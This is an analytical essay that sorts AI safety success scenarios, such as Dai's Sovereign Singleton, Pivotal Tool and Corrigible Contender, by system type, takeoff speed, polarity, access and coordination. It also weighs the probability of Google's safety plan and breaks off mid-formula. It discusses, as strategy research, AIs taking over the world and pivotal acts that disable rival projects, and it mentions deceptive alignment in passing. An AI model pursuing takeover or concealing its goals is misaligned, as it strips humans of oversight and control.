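# Naming AI success scenarios: by system type, or by takeoff speed, number of actors and access

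## Five success stories and the terms used to sort them

An AI success scenario is an account of how the development of advanced AI could turn out well. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep such systems from causing serious harm, use these scenarios to explain what their research is for. The scenarios differ in what kind of AI people build, how many groups build it, how quickly it improves, who may use it, and what governments agree on. Anyone who names or sorts the scenarios has to choose which of these differences to include in the name.

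The choice matters in practice because two people can both say they want "safe AI" and have different worlds in mind. One may picture a single machine running the planet in line with human values, and the other an obedient assistant in every household, competing with millions of others. They will disagree about which technical problems to solve first and whether anyone can realistically adopt a safety measure that makes a system weaker. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. One of them, the dominance doctrine, predicts that the first actor to create sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Someone who believes this will think a safe outcome depends heavily on who that actor is.

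Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, addressed this ambiguity in a 2019 post, *AI Safety "Success Stories"*. He observed that safety researchers often describe their long-term goal in the same few words but mean different things. He proposed asking each of them for a success story, a scenario in which their line of research helps bring about a good outcome. The answers show what the research is aiming at and let outsiders compare how ambitious and difficult different lines of work are. Dai credited this use of the phrase to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. In the comments, Donald Hobson objected that the field is so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. The reply was that this is true only to some extent, since work on safe question-answering systems, for example, seems to be motivated by a particular story.

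### System types

Much of the vocabulary in Dai's list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far surpass human intelligence. In its tenth chapter, Bostrom divides such machines into "castes". A more neutral term is "system type", meaning the kind of AI people build, described by how it acts and takes instructions. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarises the first three types in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie, or more plainly a "task AI", carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing objectives that may be broad and long-range.

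The fourth type, tool AI, is software that people use and that pursues no goals of its own. Grace's notes, *Superintelligence 16* (2014), illustrate it with an example from Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of the idea. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user takes it or changes the settings and looks again. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human to consider. Bostrom doubts that this distinction would hold in a very powerful system, since a strong enough search for solutions may behave much like the pursuit of a goal.

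The types are only loosely separated. Bostrom considers the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one, and he points out that each type could more or less emulate the others. The types therefore differ in how humans try to control them, not in what they can ultimately do. Grace suggests that two scales underlie the types: goal-directedness, the extent to which an AI acts on a set of preferences, and oversight, the extent to which humans keep a say in what it does. A sovereign is high in goal-directedness and low in oversight, but it need not be powerful. By her reading, an AI that held an office job and never tried to take over anything would also count as a sovereign.

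The system type therefore doesn't specify how powerful an AI is, how many of its kind exist or how fast it came about. Bostrom discusses those questions elsewhere in the book. Chapter 4 covers the speed of the transition to superintelligence, chapter 5 covers whether the front-runner gains a lasting lead, and chapter 11 covers worlds in which no single AI takes over. *Strategic AGI typology*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, links the types more closely to circumstances. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more.) Its classes include AIs that people could build only under certain circumstances, or would want only given certain background assumptions.

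### The five stories

Dai lists his stories roughly in the order he first came across them. He names each after the AI in it, which one commenter found slightly confusing.

The Sovereign Singleton, also known as Friendly AI, is an autonomous AGI of superhuman intelligence that takes over the world and optimises it according to a specification of human values. The specification may be indirect, such as a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the strategy for reaching this outcome as racing to build the first self-improving AGI and hoping that it improves fast enough to eclipse and cripple rivals who are only slightly behind, after which the future depends on that one AI's values.

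In the Pivotal Tool story, people build an oracle or a task AI and use it for a pivotal act, a single limited action that greatly changes the odds of a good outcome. The system then stops and waits for instructions. The standard example is preventing any hostile superintelligence from being created, at least for a time. In the comments, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, imagined a user asking for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption to the existing order as possible. The word "tool" in the name can mislead readers of Bostrom, because neither of Dai's two systems has to be a tool AI in Bostrom's sense.

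A Corrigible Contender is a semi-autonomous AGI with no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on its understanding of what a particular person or group wants in the short term. It is "corrigible" because it accepts correction, redirection and shutdown by the people it acts for. It is a "contender" because many such systems, each answering to different users, compete with one another and with any unaligned AGIs (systems whose goals conflict with human interests) for resources and eventually for influence over the future.

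In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the major powers coordinate to limit the development or deployment of AI, which gives safety researchers time to work out how to build AI that is both very capable and very safe. In the meantime, limited and relatively safe AIs help cure diseases and solve pressing technical problems, though they are less capable than the best AIs that could be built. Dai believed he got this story from Shah. Shah recalled a similar one, in which humans stay in charge and use AI to improve their decisions and technology, but he had left open how much coordination the world would need.

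In the Research Assistant story, an AGI project with a small lead builds AIs to extend that lead. These AIs may help with safety research or with making AI more capable. They could be oracles, imitations of human researchers, or narrow systems that earn money for more computing power and staff. This story is a step toward one of the other four.

Dai left out two combinations, the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton, for lack of space. In these names, "sovereign" and "corrigible" describe how the AI behaves, while "singleton" and "contender" describe its position among rivals. He also omitted Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's model of advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services, because he could not visualise it clearly enough as a success story to fill in its column.

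### Dai's comparison table

Dai compared the stories on seven points. The columns below run from low autonomy to high.

| Point of comparison | Research Assistant | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Sovereign Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Ambition and difficulty of the safety work | Low | Low | Medium | High | Very High |
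| Reliance on human safety | Medium | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Capability advantage required | Low | None | High | None | High |
| Tolerates a capability trade-off for safety | Some | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Controlled access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Autonomy is the opposite of keeping a human in the loop. Of the seven rows, the autonomy row is closest to the system type because it describes how much the AI does without asking.

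The row on ambition and difficulty gives Dai's estimate of how hard the safety problems in each story are to solve. He called it subjective and invited disagreement. A sovereign gets the highest mark because nobody will be able to correct it later, so its values have to be right from the start. Arbital likewise describes an autonomous AGI, one that neither needs nor accepts further direction, as the hardest kind of friendly AI to build.

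Readers had the most trouble with the row on reliance on human safety. It measures how far a story depends on humans being safe, or on somebody solving the problems that make them unsafe. Besides bad intentions, the worry is that an obedient AI could give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or produce extremely persuasive but wrong philosophical arguments for users who sincerely wanted to know the truth. A sovereign scores low here because humans stop steering once it runs, whereas people using a task AI face temptation for as long as they use it.

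Krueger disputed the "High" for the Pivotal Tool because he had pictured highly competent, safety-conscious developers whose pivotal act would prevent such problems from arising. The reply distinguished how much a story relies on human judgement from how likely that judgement is to fail. Careful developers make failure less likely, but the story still relies on their judgement just as much. This is a sound reading of the row, though Krueger still found the term "human safety" too vague to fill in the cells himself. Another commenter would have moved the Corrigible Contender from "High" to "Medium", arguing that such an AI follows what its users would want on reflection and doesn't depend on their stated preferences.

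The next row shows whether the safe AI must be more capable than the other agents in the world. The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool need a large advantage, since each has to impose something on everybody else. The Contender needs no advantage, because it only has to keep up with the other agents. The Research Assistant starts with a small lead and tries to widen it.

A related question is whether a story can tolerate a capability trade-off. Many safety measures make a system weaker than an unaligned one that someone else could build with the same resources. This trade-off is tolerable if nobody is racing, or if a project is far ahead of its rivals and then keeps new competitors from arising. A Contender cannot tolerate it, because a weaker system loses influence to its competitors year after year.

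The two remaining rows describe the world around the AI. One shows whether the story assumes global coordination strong enough to keep unaligned competitors from arising, and only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver has a "Yes". The other shows whether only a small number of people have access to the safe AI, which is true in every story except the Corrigible Contender.

### World conditions

A world condition is a fact about the setting, rather than the AI, that the outcome depends on. Four come up often in disputes about success stories: takeoff speed, polarity, access and coordination.

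Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the scheme from Bostrom's fourth chapter, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one between minutes and days. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence changes as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

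Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. Takeoff is fast when optimization power is large relative to recalcitrance, for example because the AI has begun doing most of the work of improving itself.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" differently in *The polarity problem*. For them, it ends once an AGI is at large and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which could happen well before it is superintelligent. Two authors who both write "fast takeoff" may therefore mean that different parts of the same process are fast.

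Polarity is the number of actors that hold AI near the frontier, the most capable level that anyone has reached. The world is unipolar if there is one such actor and multipolar if there are several. The actor may be a company, a state or an AI acting for itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask more narrowly whether one superintelligence or several will end up shaping the future. Their answer can differ from a count of developers, since one company could build many superintelligent systems that compete with each other.

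A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. An actor with this advantage can go on to form a singleton, a term that people often treat as a synonym for a unipolar world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic could fill that role, and so could a moral code that spread to everyone and enforced itself. A singleton may also contain a great variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A world republic that supervised ten rival AI companies would thus be a singleton with a multipolar AI industry. The AI industry can also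 be unipolar without a singleton, as when one company is years ahead of all others but still has to obey its government.

Coordination means that states or companies agree to limit or pace AI and keep to the agreement. It ranges from a shared testing rule to a worldwide halt. In Bostrom's account, the one essential property that all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, but independent powers can also coordinate to a lesser degree while remaining free to leave the agreement.

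Finally, access control limits who may use an AI system and for what. For example, a developer may let everyone ask the system for help with a tax return but let only a few vetted laboratories use it for work on dangerous viruses.

### Polarity and access

Polarity and access are easy to run together, because both seem to measure how widely AI has spread. Four simple cases keep them apart.

| | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
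|---|---|---|
| One developer | One company serves a billion users | One company serves ten users |
| Ten developers | Ten companies each serve anyone who asks | Ten companies each keep their system for their own staff |

The row depends on who could build, retrain or switch off a frontier system, and the column depends on who can use one. In the top left cell, a billion people use frontier AI every day, but the world is still unipolar because one company can change how the system behaves, raise its price or withdraw it overnight, and its users have no alternative. In the bottom right cell, ordinary people have no more access to AI than in the top right cell, but the developers' situation is quite different because each of the ten has nine rivals to watch, race or bargain with.

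Releasing a model with open weights widens access and can also change the polarity. Anyone can run and modify the published parameters, so the developer can no longer withdraw the system, and some of its former users may become developers themselves. A developer that only answers requests over the internet can still withdraw the system, however many customers it has.

Dai's table covers both variables, though its closest row to polarity is the required capability advantage. That row has "None" for both the Corrigible Contender and the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, so neither story needs one project to be ahead of the rest. The two stories differ on controlled access, which is "No" for the Contender and "Yes" for the Improver.

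## Writing out the assumptions a name leaves out

The Corrigible Contender and the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver differ in access. Dai's table includes this difference but their names don't, so someone who uses only the names in an argument leaves it out.

Dai had invited suggestions for better names, and readers raised this problem in the comments on the post. One asked whether a success story covers only how AI develops, or also who deploys it and how. Another replied that the row on controlled access seems to include at least part of deployment in each story. The same reader pointed out that "Sovereign Singleton" could mean the AI itself, or the AI together with all the other assumptions about how having that kind of AI leads to a "win", such as a hard (fast) takeoff.

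Because of the two meanings, two people can agree that a Sovereign Singleton is unrealistic for different reasons. One may think that nobody will manage to specify human values well enough for an AI that accepts no correction. The other may think that people could build such an AI, but that no project will ever be far enough ahead for its AI to take over the world. Research on how to specify values could change the first person's mind but not the second's.

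### Checking the complaint against the table

The system type doesn't settle the rest of a story. Stories with similar AIs often have different entries elsewhere in Dai's table, and stories with different AIs can have matching ones. For example, the Sovereign Singleton has high autonomy and the Pivotal Tool has low autonomy, but they have the same entries for required capability advantage, tolerance of a capability trade-off, global coordination and controlled access.

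The three stories with low autonomy are less alike. Each requires a different capability advantage, and all three have the same entry in only one of the four rows, controlled access.

| Pair of stories | Autonomy | Matching entries in the four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton and Pivotal Tool | High and low | 4 |
| Pivotal Tool and Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Both low | 2 |
| Pivotal Tool and Research Assistant | Both low | 2 |
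| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver and Research Assistant | Both low | 1 |

The remaining two rows, on the difficulty of the safety work and the reliance on human safety, show the opposite pattern. The Improver and the Research Assistant have the same entries, while the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool differ. The system type indicates something about how hard the technical problem is and how much depends on the people in charge, but much less about the setting.

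This test covers only five stories, and the entries are one person's judgement. The entries are also coarse, since "High" covers both a lead large enough to take over the world and a lead large enough for one limited act. The row on trade-offs partly repeats the rows on advantage and coordination. The match between the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool still shows that two very different AIs can require much the same conditions in the world.

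The complaint is also less justified for some names than for others. "Singleton" and "Contender" already describe polarity, and Dai regarded the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton as simple recombinations of the stories he had included. One commenter described a world much like the Sovereign Contender, in which many sovereign AIs control different countries or territories and implement different values. Some of these places would be close to the best an aligned AI could achieve, and others would be completely inhuman. The commenter called this a "semi-success" and thought a slow takeoff could lead to it.

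The names "Pivotal Tool" and "Research Assistant" don't indicate the number of rivals. Even "Singleton" describes only how a scenario ends. The AI might have reached that position in a week from a tiny lead, or over several years from a long one. The table has no row for takeoff speed or the number of actors. Its row on required capability advantage gives the size of the lead, but not how fast the leader is moving or how many rivals it has. So a hard takeoff, the assumption that the complaining reader chose as an example, is missing from both the name and the table.

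### Sorting by claims about the world

In 2022, a forum user made a broader version of the same point. The user wanted to assess non-technical proposals for surviving misaligned AI, such as getting rival AI companies to cooperate, and asked whether anything like Dai's list existed for that purpose. The user wrote that Dai's post came close but was mostly about the form the AI ends up taking, not how people get there.

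The author wanted the path because a proposal can conflict with its supporter's other beliefs. One example was a person who hopes to promote cooperation between AI companies by explaining the risks to their researchers, but who is extremely pessimistic about any cooperative regulation. The author called this incoherent, which is too strong, since a handful of companies might manage an informal understanding even where legislatures fail. But the person still needs to explain why one kind of cooperation is so much easier than the other. Supporters of a pivotal act also need to explain where the AI will come from, whether its safety depends on human operators, and how long it will need human-run infrastructure.

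Ivan Vendrov replied that he would love to see safety stories sorted by claims about the world. He gave six examples of worlds in which one could ask what a successful intervention looks like:

- Governments never sign a serious global treaty on AI.
- Deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training while concealing other goals, turns out not to be a problem.
- Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings, becomes impractical for large models.
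- Collections of narrow AI services turn out to be more economical than AI agents.
- Training many agents together becomes the dominant way of building AI.
- A shortage of hardware, software or talent leaves one clear leader with nobody close behind.

The treaty assumption concerns coordination, and the lone-leader assumption concerns polarity. The other four are technical claims about how AI will work, which the usual world conditions don't cover, so a full list of a story's assumptions needs both world conditions and technical claims. Vendrov wanted the field to spread its bets across all the plausible worlds in which intervention could help, and he thought it was far from doing so.

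The week before, he had published an essay that sorts interventions differently. It starts from a baseline story in which a company called Magma develops a transformative AI system, runs safety checks, deploys the system slowly with careful monitoring, and still causes a catastrophe. The story has three parts: a decision maker (Magma), a technology (the unsafe AI) and the wider world that the AI destroys. To change the ending, an intervention has to change at least one of these parts.

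Researchers might change the technology by inventing a safer training method that Magma adopts, or an interpretability tool that exposes the danger in time for Magma to abort. They might change the decision maker by winning a treaty that binds Magma, persuading its engineers to work only for careful companies, or putting somebody more cautious in charge. They might change the wider world by fixing security holes before an AI exploits them, regulating companies that make DNA to order, or building shelters.

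Vendrov asked for a classification by claims about the world, but this scheme still sorts stories by where people intervene. He described his baseline story as mostly agnostic about takeoff speed. His standard of success is lower than Dai's, because an intervention counts if it prevents this one catastrophe, even if it gives humanity only a few more months.

The scheme is still useful for finding assumptions, because each kind of intervention has typical ones. A safer training method helps only if Magma knows about it, can use it and has a reason to. A treaty helps only if its enforcement reaches the leading company. Putting a more careful company in the lead helps only if that company uses its lead to stop Magma somehow. Otherwise Magma would still deploy its system at roughly the same time, or even earlier if it learned something from the new leader.

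### The flip test

A simple procedure brings such assumptions out:

1. List every condition that the story needs, including facts about the AI, the people who run it and the world around them.
2. Reverse one condition and leave the others as they are.
3. Retell the story and ask whether it still ends well.
4. Restore that condition and go on to the next.

A full description of a scenario has to include any condition that would ruin the ending if reversed, but it can leave out the others.

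In one example of the test, Vendrov imagines a safe and an unsafe method of building transformative AI. The safe method needs twice the computing power for the same performance, so by default everybody chooses the unsafe one. Researchers could discover ten further improvements for each method, each of which would halve the computing power required. In a well-timed burst of work, researchers then find two improvements for the safe method. It now needs a quarter of the computing power it did before, which is half of what the unsafe method needs. Researchers and companies switch to the safe method, improve it further, and abandon the unsafe one.

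Vendrov explicitly assumes that an improvement to one method doesn't help the other. If improvements did carry over, the two discoveries would make both methods four times as efficient, the safe one would still need twice the computing power, and nobody would switch. The happy ending therefore depends on a technical fact that a name such as "safe AI wins the market" would leave out. It also depends on researchers being willing to change methods. If they stay loyal to the one they already know, the safe method gets ahead for a while but doesn't attract the effort that was supposed to keep it there.

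Reversing one condition at a time can miss conditions that substitute for each other. Shah's version of the quality-of-life story, for example, leaves the amount of coordination open. The world may not need much coordination if the helpful AI can be safe without losing competitiveness, but it needs a great deal if powerful unaligned AI turns out to be very easy to build. Someone who assumes a safe, competitive AI and removes coordination will find that the story still works, and may wrongly conclude that coordination never matters. When a reversal seems harmless, it helps to look for another condition that makes up for it and reverse the two together.

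### The Pivotal Tool, condition by condition

The Pivotal Tool suits the full test because its name leaves out so much about the setting. The table uses Krueger's version, in which the users ask for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects, and lists the main conditions and what happens when each is reversed.

| Condition | Reversed | Does the story still end well? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does what its users meant and then stops | It misreads the instruction or keeps going | No |
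| The project is far ahead of its rivals | Several projects have equally capable AIs | Probably not, because a rival can resist the shutdown or attempt its own |
| Only a few people can instruct the AI | Anyone can | No, because somebody can order it to undo the act |
| Those people use it carefully | They are reckless or want power for themselves | No |
| The act lasts until researchers can build safe AI of greater ability | It wears off early | No, because the original danger returns |
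| Governments do not coordinate | They agree to limit AI | Yes, and the act may be unnecessary |
| Takeoff is fast | Takeoff is slow | It depends on whether the project can still get far ahead |

Dai's "No" on coordination for the Pivotal Tool means that the story doesn't assume strong coordination, not that it needs governments to be at odds. A description of the Pivotal Tool can therefore leave coordination out. Coordination could make up for a missing lead, since several equally advanced projects might agree on a joint shutdown, but that would be a different story, which would rely on an agreement instead of a lead.

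Commenters argued most about what happens after the act. One thought that once the act had prevented all hostile superintelligences, researchers would be working in a much safer environment, even if they needed decades more to solve alignment. The person who replied doubted that it would be much safer, because the project would own an extremely powerful AI that takes human commands, many people and governments would want to get hold of it, and the project's unilateral action would have destabilised international politics. That person also asked what the project would do next to stay safe.

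The commenter answered that an act counts as pivotal only if it changes the odds enough, so an act with such a bad aftermath might not qualify. The commenter is right about Arbital's definition, but under that definition, calling an act "pivotal" already assumes that the aftermath is manageable. A critic who doubts this will seem to have misunderstood the term. It is clearer to describe the act in neutral words, such as "shuts down all rival projects", and to list the manageable aftermath as a separate condition.

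The assumptions also depend on which act the project chooses. Another of Arbital's examples is to upload fifty safety researchers, which means copying their minds onto computers, and run them at a thousand times normal speed. They would do 50,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. This plan might cause less political upheaval because the project wouldn't have to disable anyone's hardware. However, the project would have to be the first with uploading technology, and the uploaded researchers would have to finish before a rival deploys something dangerous. So two people who support the "Pivotal Tool" may be relying on quite different assumptions.

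The same test separates the Pivotal Tool from the Sovereign Singleton, which looked similar in the rows about the setting. Both fail without a large lead, but only the Pivotal Tool scenario fails if the people in charge become reckless after launch.

### Eight conditions in one plan

Writing out the conditions can also change how likely a story looks. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, does this for the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which he considers the best from any frontier AI company. (He drafted his post soon after the plan came out, and he cautions that he isn't sure about the current state of the companies' plans.) He finds that the plan depends on at least eight conditions:

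1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities if a system has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy enough to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
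6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research when something else would be more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

None of these is obviously false, and the plan states the absence of sudden jumps openly. But Dickens argues that the whole plan fails if any one of them does, so it can be unlikely to work even when every condition is probably true. He attaches no numbers to them. As an illustration, suppose that each has a 90% chance of holding and that they are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all eight hold is then

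0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. At 95% each, the result would be about 66%. For the plan as a whole to have a 90% chance, each condition would need to be almost 99% likely.

The conditions are surely not independent. Steady progress, for example, makes it more likely that there will be time to work out safeguards. If alignment turns out to be easy, a fairly weak AI can solve it, and a fairly weak AI is less likely to threaten anyone's survival. The correct calculation takes the chance of the first condition, multiplies it by the chance of the second given that the first holds, then by the chance of the third given that the first two hold, and so on:

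P(all eight) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁, C₂) × … × P(C₈ | C₁, …, C₇)

Here P means "the chance of", C₁ to C₈ are the conditions, and the vertical bar means "given".

Dependence between the conditions can change the answer a lot. If the eight conditions always hold or fail together, the chance that all hold is 90%. If no two ever fail at once, their 10% chances of failure add up to 80%, which leaves the plan a 20% chance. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a single background fact affects all eight conditions and has an 80% chance of being favourable. Each condition independently has a 98% chance of holding if the fact is favourable and a 58% chance if it is unfavourable. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is now about 68%.

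Most of the connections in Google's list seem to be of this helpful kind, so 43% is probably too low if 90% is right for each condition. But 90% may not be right, since Dickens regards some of the conditions as questionable. He also says he kept the list short. The calculation gives only the chance that the plan works as written. If a condition failed, people might still improvise another solution, or the danger might turn out to be smaller than expected.

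Counting conditions without weighing them can mislead too. In the discussion under the 2022 question, one participant counted the dependencies of several endgames and concluded that humanity's odds looked better with a unipolar takeover, but admitted that the count ignored how plausible each dependency was. That omission matters a lot, because a story with one condition that has a 20% chance is much less likely than a story with five independent conditions at 90% each, which has a 59% chance. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the conditions, so an author can make a rival's story look very unlikely by splitting each of its assumptions into three. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability is what matters, though he expects that fewer conditions will generally mean a better chance.

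Alternatives raise the probability instead. The condition about the AI that helps with alignment research can hold in three ways. If each had an even chance and they were independent, at least one would hold 87.5% of the time. Dickens wants whole plans to have this structure and calls such plans "breadth-first". In his outline, one action depends on condition A, another works without A but depends on B, and a third works without either but depends on C. The effort then succeeds even if two of the three conditions fail. If the conditions are independent and each has a 70% chance, at least one holds about 97% of the time, whereas a plan that needed all three would have about a 34% chance.

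The benefit shrinks if the alternatives share a hidden condition. Google's plan has two lines of defence: training a model not to pursue bad goals, and limiting the harm it can do if it pursues them anyway. If both are used only after a test shows that the model has become dangerous, neither will be used when the test misses the danger. Anyone who combines several success stories into one strategy should therefore list the conditions of each and look for any that they all share.

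All parts of a plan could share the assumption of steady progress. *On Google's Safety Plan*, a commentary on the company's approach, accepts that developers should mostly plan for continuous improvement, but argues that they also need a plan for a sudden, huge jump. It says the current answer to such a jump is to "push the big red alarm button". Even that requires the company to decide in advance who may press the button, who must, and what happens afterwards, because there will be little time and great pressure not to press it. Dickens wants governments to require AI companies to plan for a list of possible futures, with different plans for different takeoff speeds.

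## Sorting by takeoff speed

Dickens wants a separate plan for each takeoff speed, but two people who both expect a "fast" takeoff may mean very different speeds. In Bostrom's scheme, a takeoff in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within three years is "moderate". A government that needs five years to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it would call that fast.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on the world economy in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. At a steady growth rate g, output doubles in n years when

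(1 + g)ⁿ = 2

An economy that doubles in four years grows by 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19%, a year, and one that doubles in a year grows by 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would mean growth at about six times that rate.

Suppose that output grows by 20% a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth. It has already doubled by the end of the fourth year, so takeoff is slow. Suppose instead that growth in the first four years is 3%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and output again doubles in the fifth. It has risen by only about 23% beforehand, so takeoff is fast. The fifth-year doubling comes with less warning in the second case.

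The economic test and a test of AI capability can also give different results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. If only the narrow capabilities accelerate, AI could far surpass human researchers while world output hardly changes.

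Definitions of takeoff speed also differ in when the measured period starts and ends. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that published a set of AI scenarios in 2025, starts it when AI does half the work of AI research and development. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, starts it once a superintelligent system exists.

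| Author | Clock starts | Clock stops | "Fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI at roughly human level | AI far beyond human level | Minutes to days |
| Centre for Future Generations | AI does 50% of AI research and development | Superintelligence | Under a month ("discontinuous") |
| Luuk | Superintelligence | AI gains world-shaping power | Minutes to a couple of weeks |
| Christiano | No fixed start | First one-year doubling of world output | No complete four-year doubling beforehand |

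Suppose that in January an AI does half of a company's research, and in June the company has a superintelligence. The Centre would not count this as a discontinuous takeoff. Bostrom would call it moderate if the AI was at roughly human level in January. Under Luuk's definition, the takeoff would be measured only from June. Nobody could apply Christiano's test until output figures for several years were available.

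Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also depend on definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey led by Katja Grace in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training still read the same data very differently. Agreeing on a definition of takeoff would show which disagreements are real, but it wouldn't resolve them.

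### The missing row

For success stories, the most useful measure of takeoff speed is the time from when AI can do much of the work of AI research to when some system could overpower everyone else. In the row below, "fast" means weeks or less, and "slow" means at least a few years. The row is an addition to Dai's table, and its entries come from applying the flip test to his descriptions, with takeoff speed as the condition to reverse.

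| | Research Assistant | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Sovereign Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed required (added) | Slow until the safety work is done, then either | Slow | Either | Slow | Either |

The Sovereign Singleton needs a large advantage over its rivals. A fast takeoff can turn a short lead into such an advantage, but a lead of several years would also be enough. The commenter who called a hard takeoff one of the story's hidden assumptions was therefore only partly right. A slow takeoff also leaves more time to get the AI's values right before anyone switches it on.

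The same substitution is possible in the Pivotal Tool scenario. But the users have to stop improving the system at a level where it can carry out the act and still obeys them, which is harder in a fast takeoff. If the system goes from too weak to far beyond human level in a few days, they have hardly any time to choose an act and check the AI's plan for it.

A Corrigible Contender needs a slow takeoff because it has to keep up with its competitors. If two developers are three months apart and takeoff lasts two weeks, the first will have finished its takeoff before the second begins. The scenario could work with a fast takeoff only if all the main contenders started within days of each other.

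The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver scenario depends on a slow takeoff at first, so that the major powers have time to negotiate before anybody builds a system that no agreement could restrain. The agreement then keeps takeoff slow, so the speed is partly a result of the scenario as well as a condition for it.

The Research Assistant story depends on an interval in which AI is good enough to help with safety research but not yet dangerous. A short calculation shows what this interval has to provide. Suppose that people working at today's pace would need Y years to get from the first useful assistant to the first dangerous system. AI then speeds up capability research by a factor c and safety research by a factor s. The interval lasts Y/c years, and in that time safety researchers complete

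s × Y / c

years' worth of work at today's pace. If Y is four and AI speeds up both kinds of research fivefold, the interval shrinks to less than ten months. Safety researchers complete four years' worth of work in it, exactly as much as they would have done without any assistants. If the safety problem needs ten years' worth of work, AI has to speed up safety research at least 2.5 times as much as capability research.

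That may be hard to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, and checking that a program runs faster is usually easier than checking that a system is safe. A project could use its assistants mainly for safety, but it can hold back on capability only while it keeps its lead over less careful rivals. If the interval is long enough and researchers finish the safety work, a sudden jump afterwards does much less harm, which is why the entry ends with "then either".

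None of the five stories strictly needs a fast takeoff. The takeoff speed row matches the row on required capability advantage. The two stories marked "High" there can work at either speed, and the three marked "Low" or "None" need a slow takeoff. This makes sense because a fast takeoff tends to give somebody a large advantage, which doesn't fit a story in which nobody has one. Sorting by speed therefore doesn't group these five stories in a new way, but it is useful because researchers can collect evidence on speed now, before anyone has a decisive lead.

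### Evidence on feedback in AI research

Much of this evidence concerns a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Cunningham of METR, which measures AI capabilities, and his co-authors ask when this loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities would become infinite in a finite time.

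Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. Progress in efficiency accelerates by itself if

A + (B × C) > 1

Here A measures how strongly existing efficiency affects the rate of new improvements, B measures how strongly AI capability affects that rate, and C measures how strongly efficiency affects capability. In industries from farming to semiconductors, A is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, found the same for software. Any acceleration therefore has to come from B × C, the feedback loop through AI capability.

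To compare the model with data, the team rearranged the condition:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

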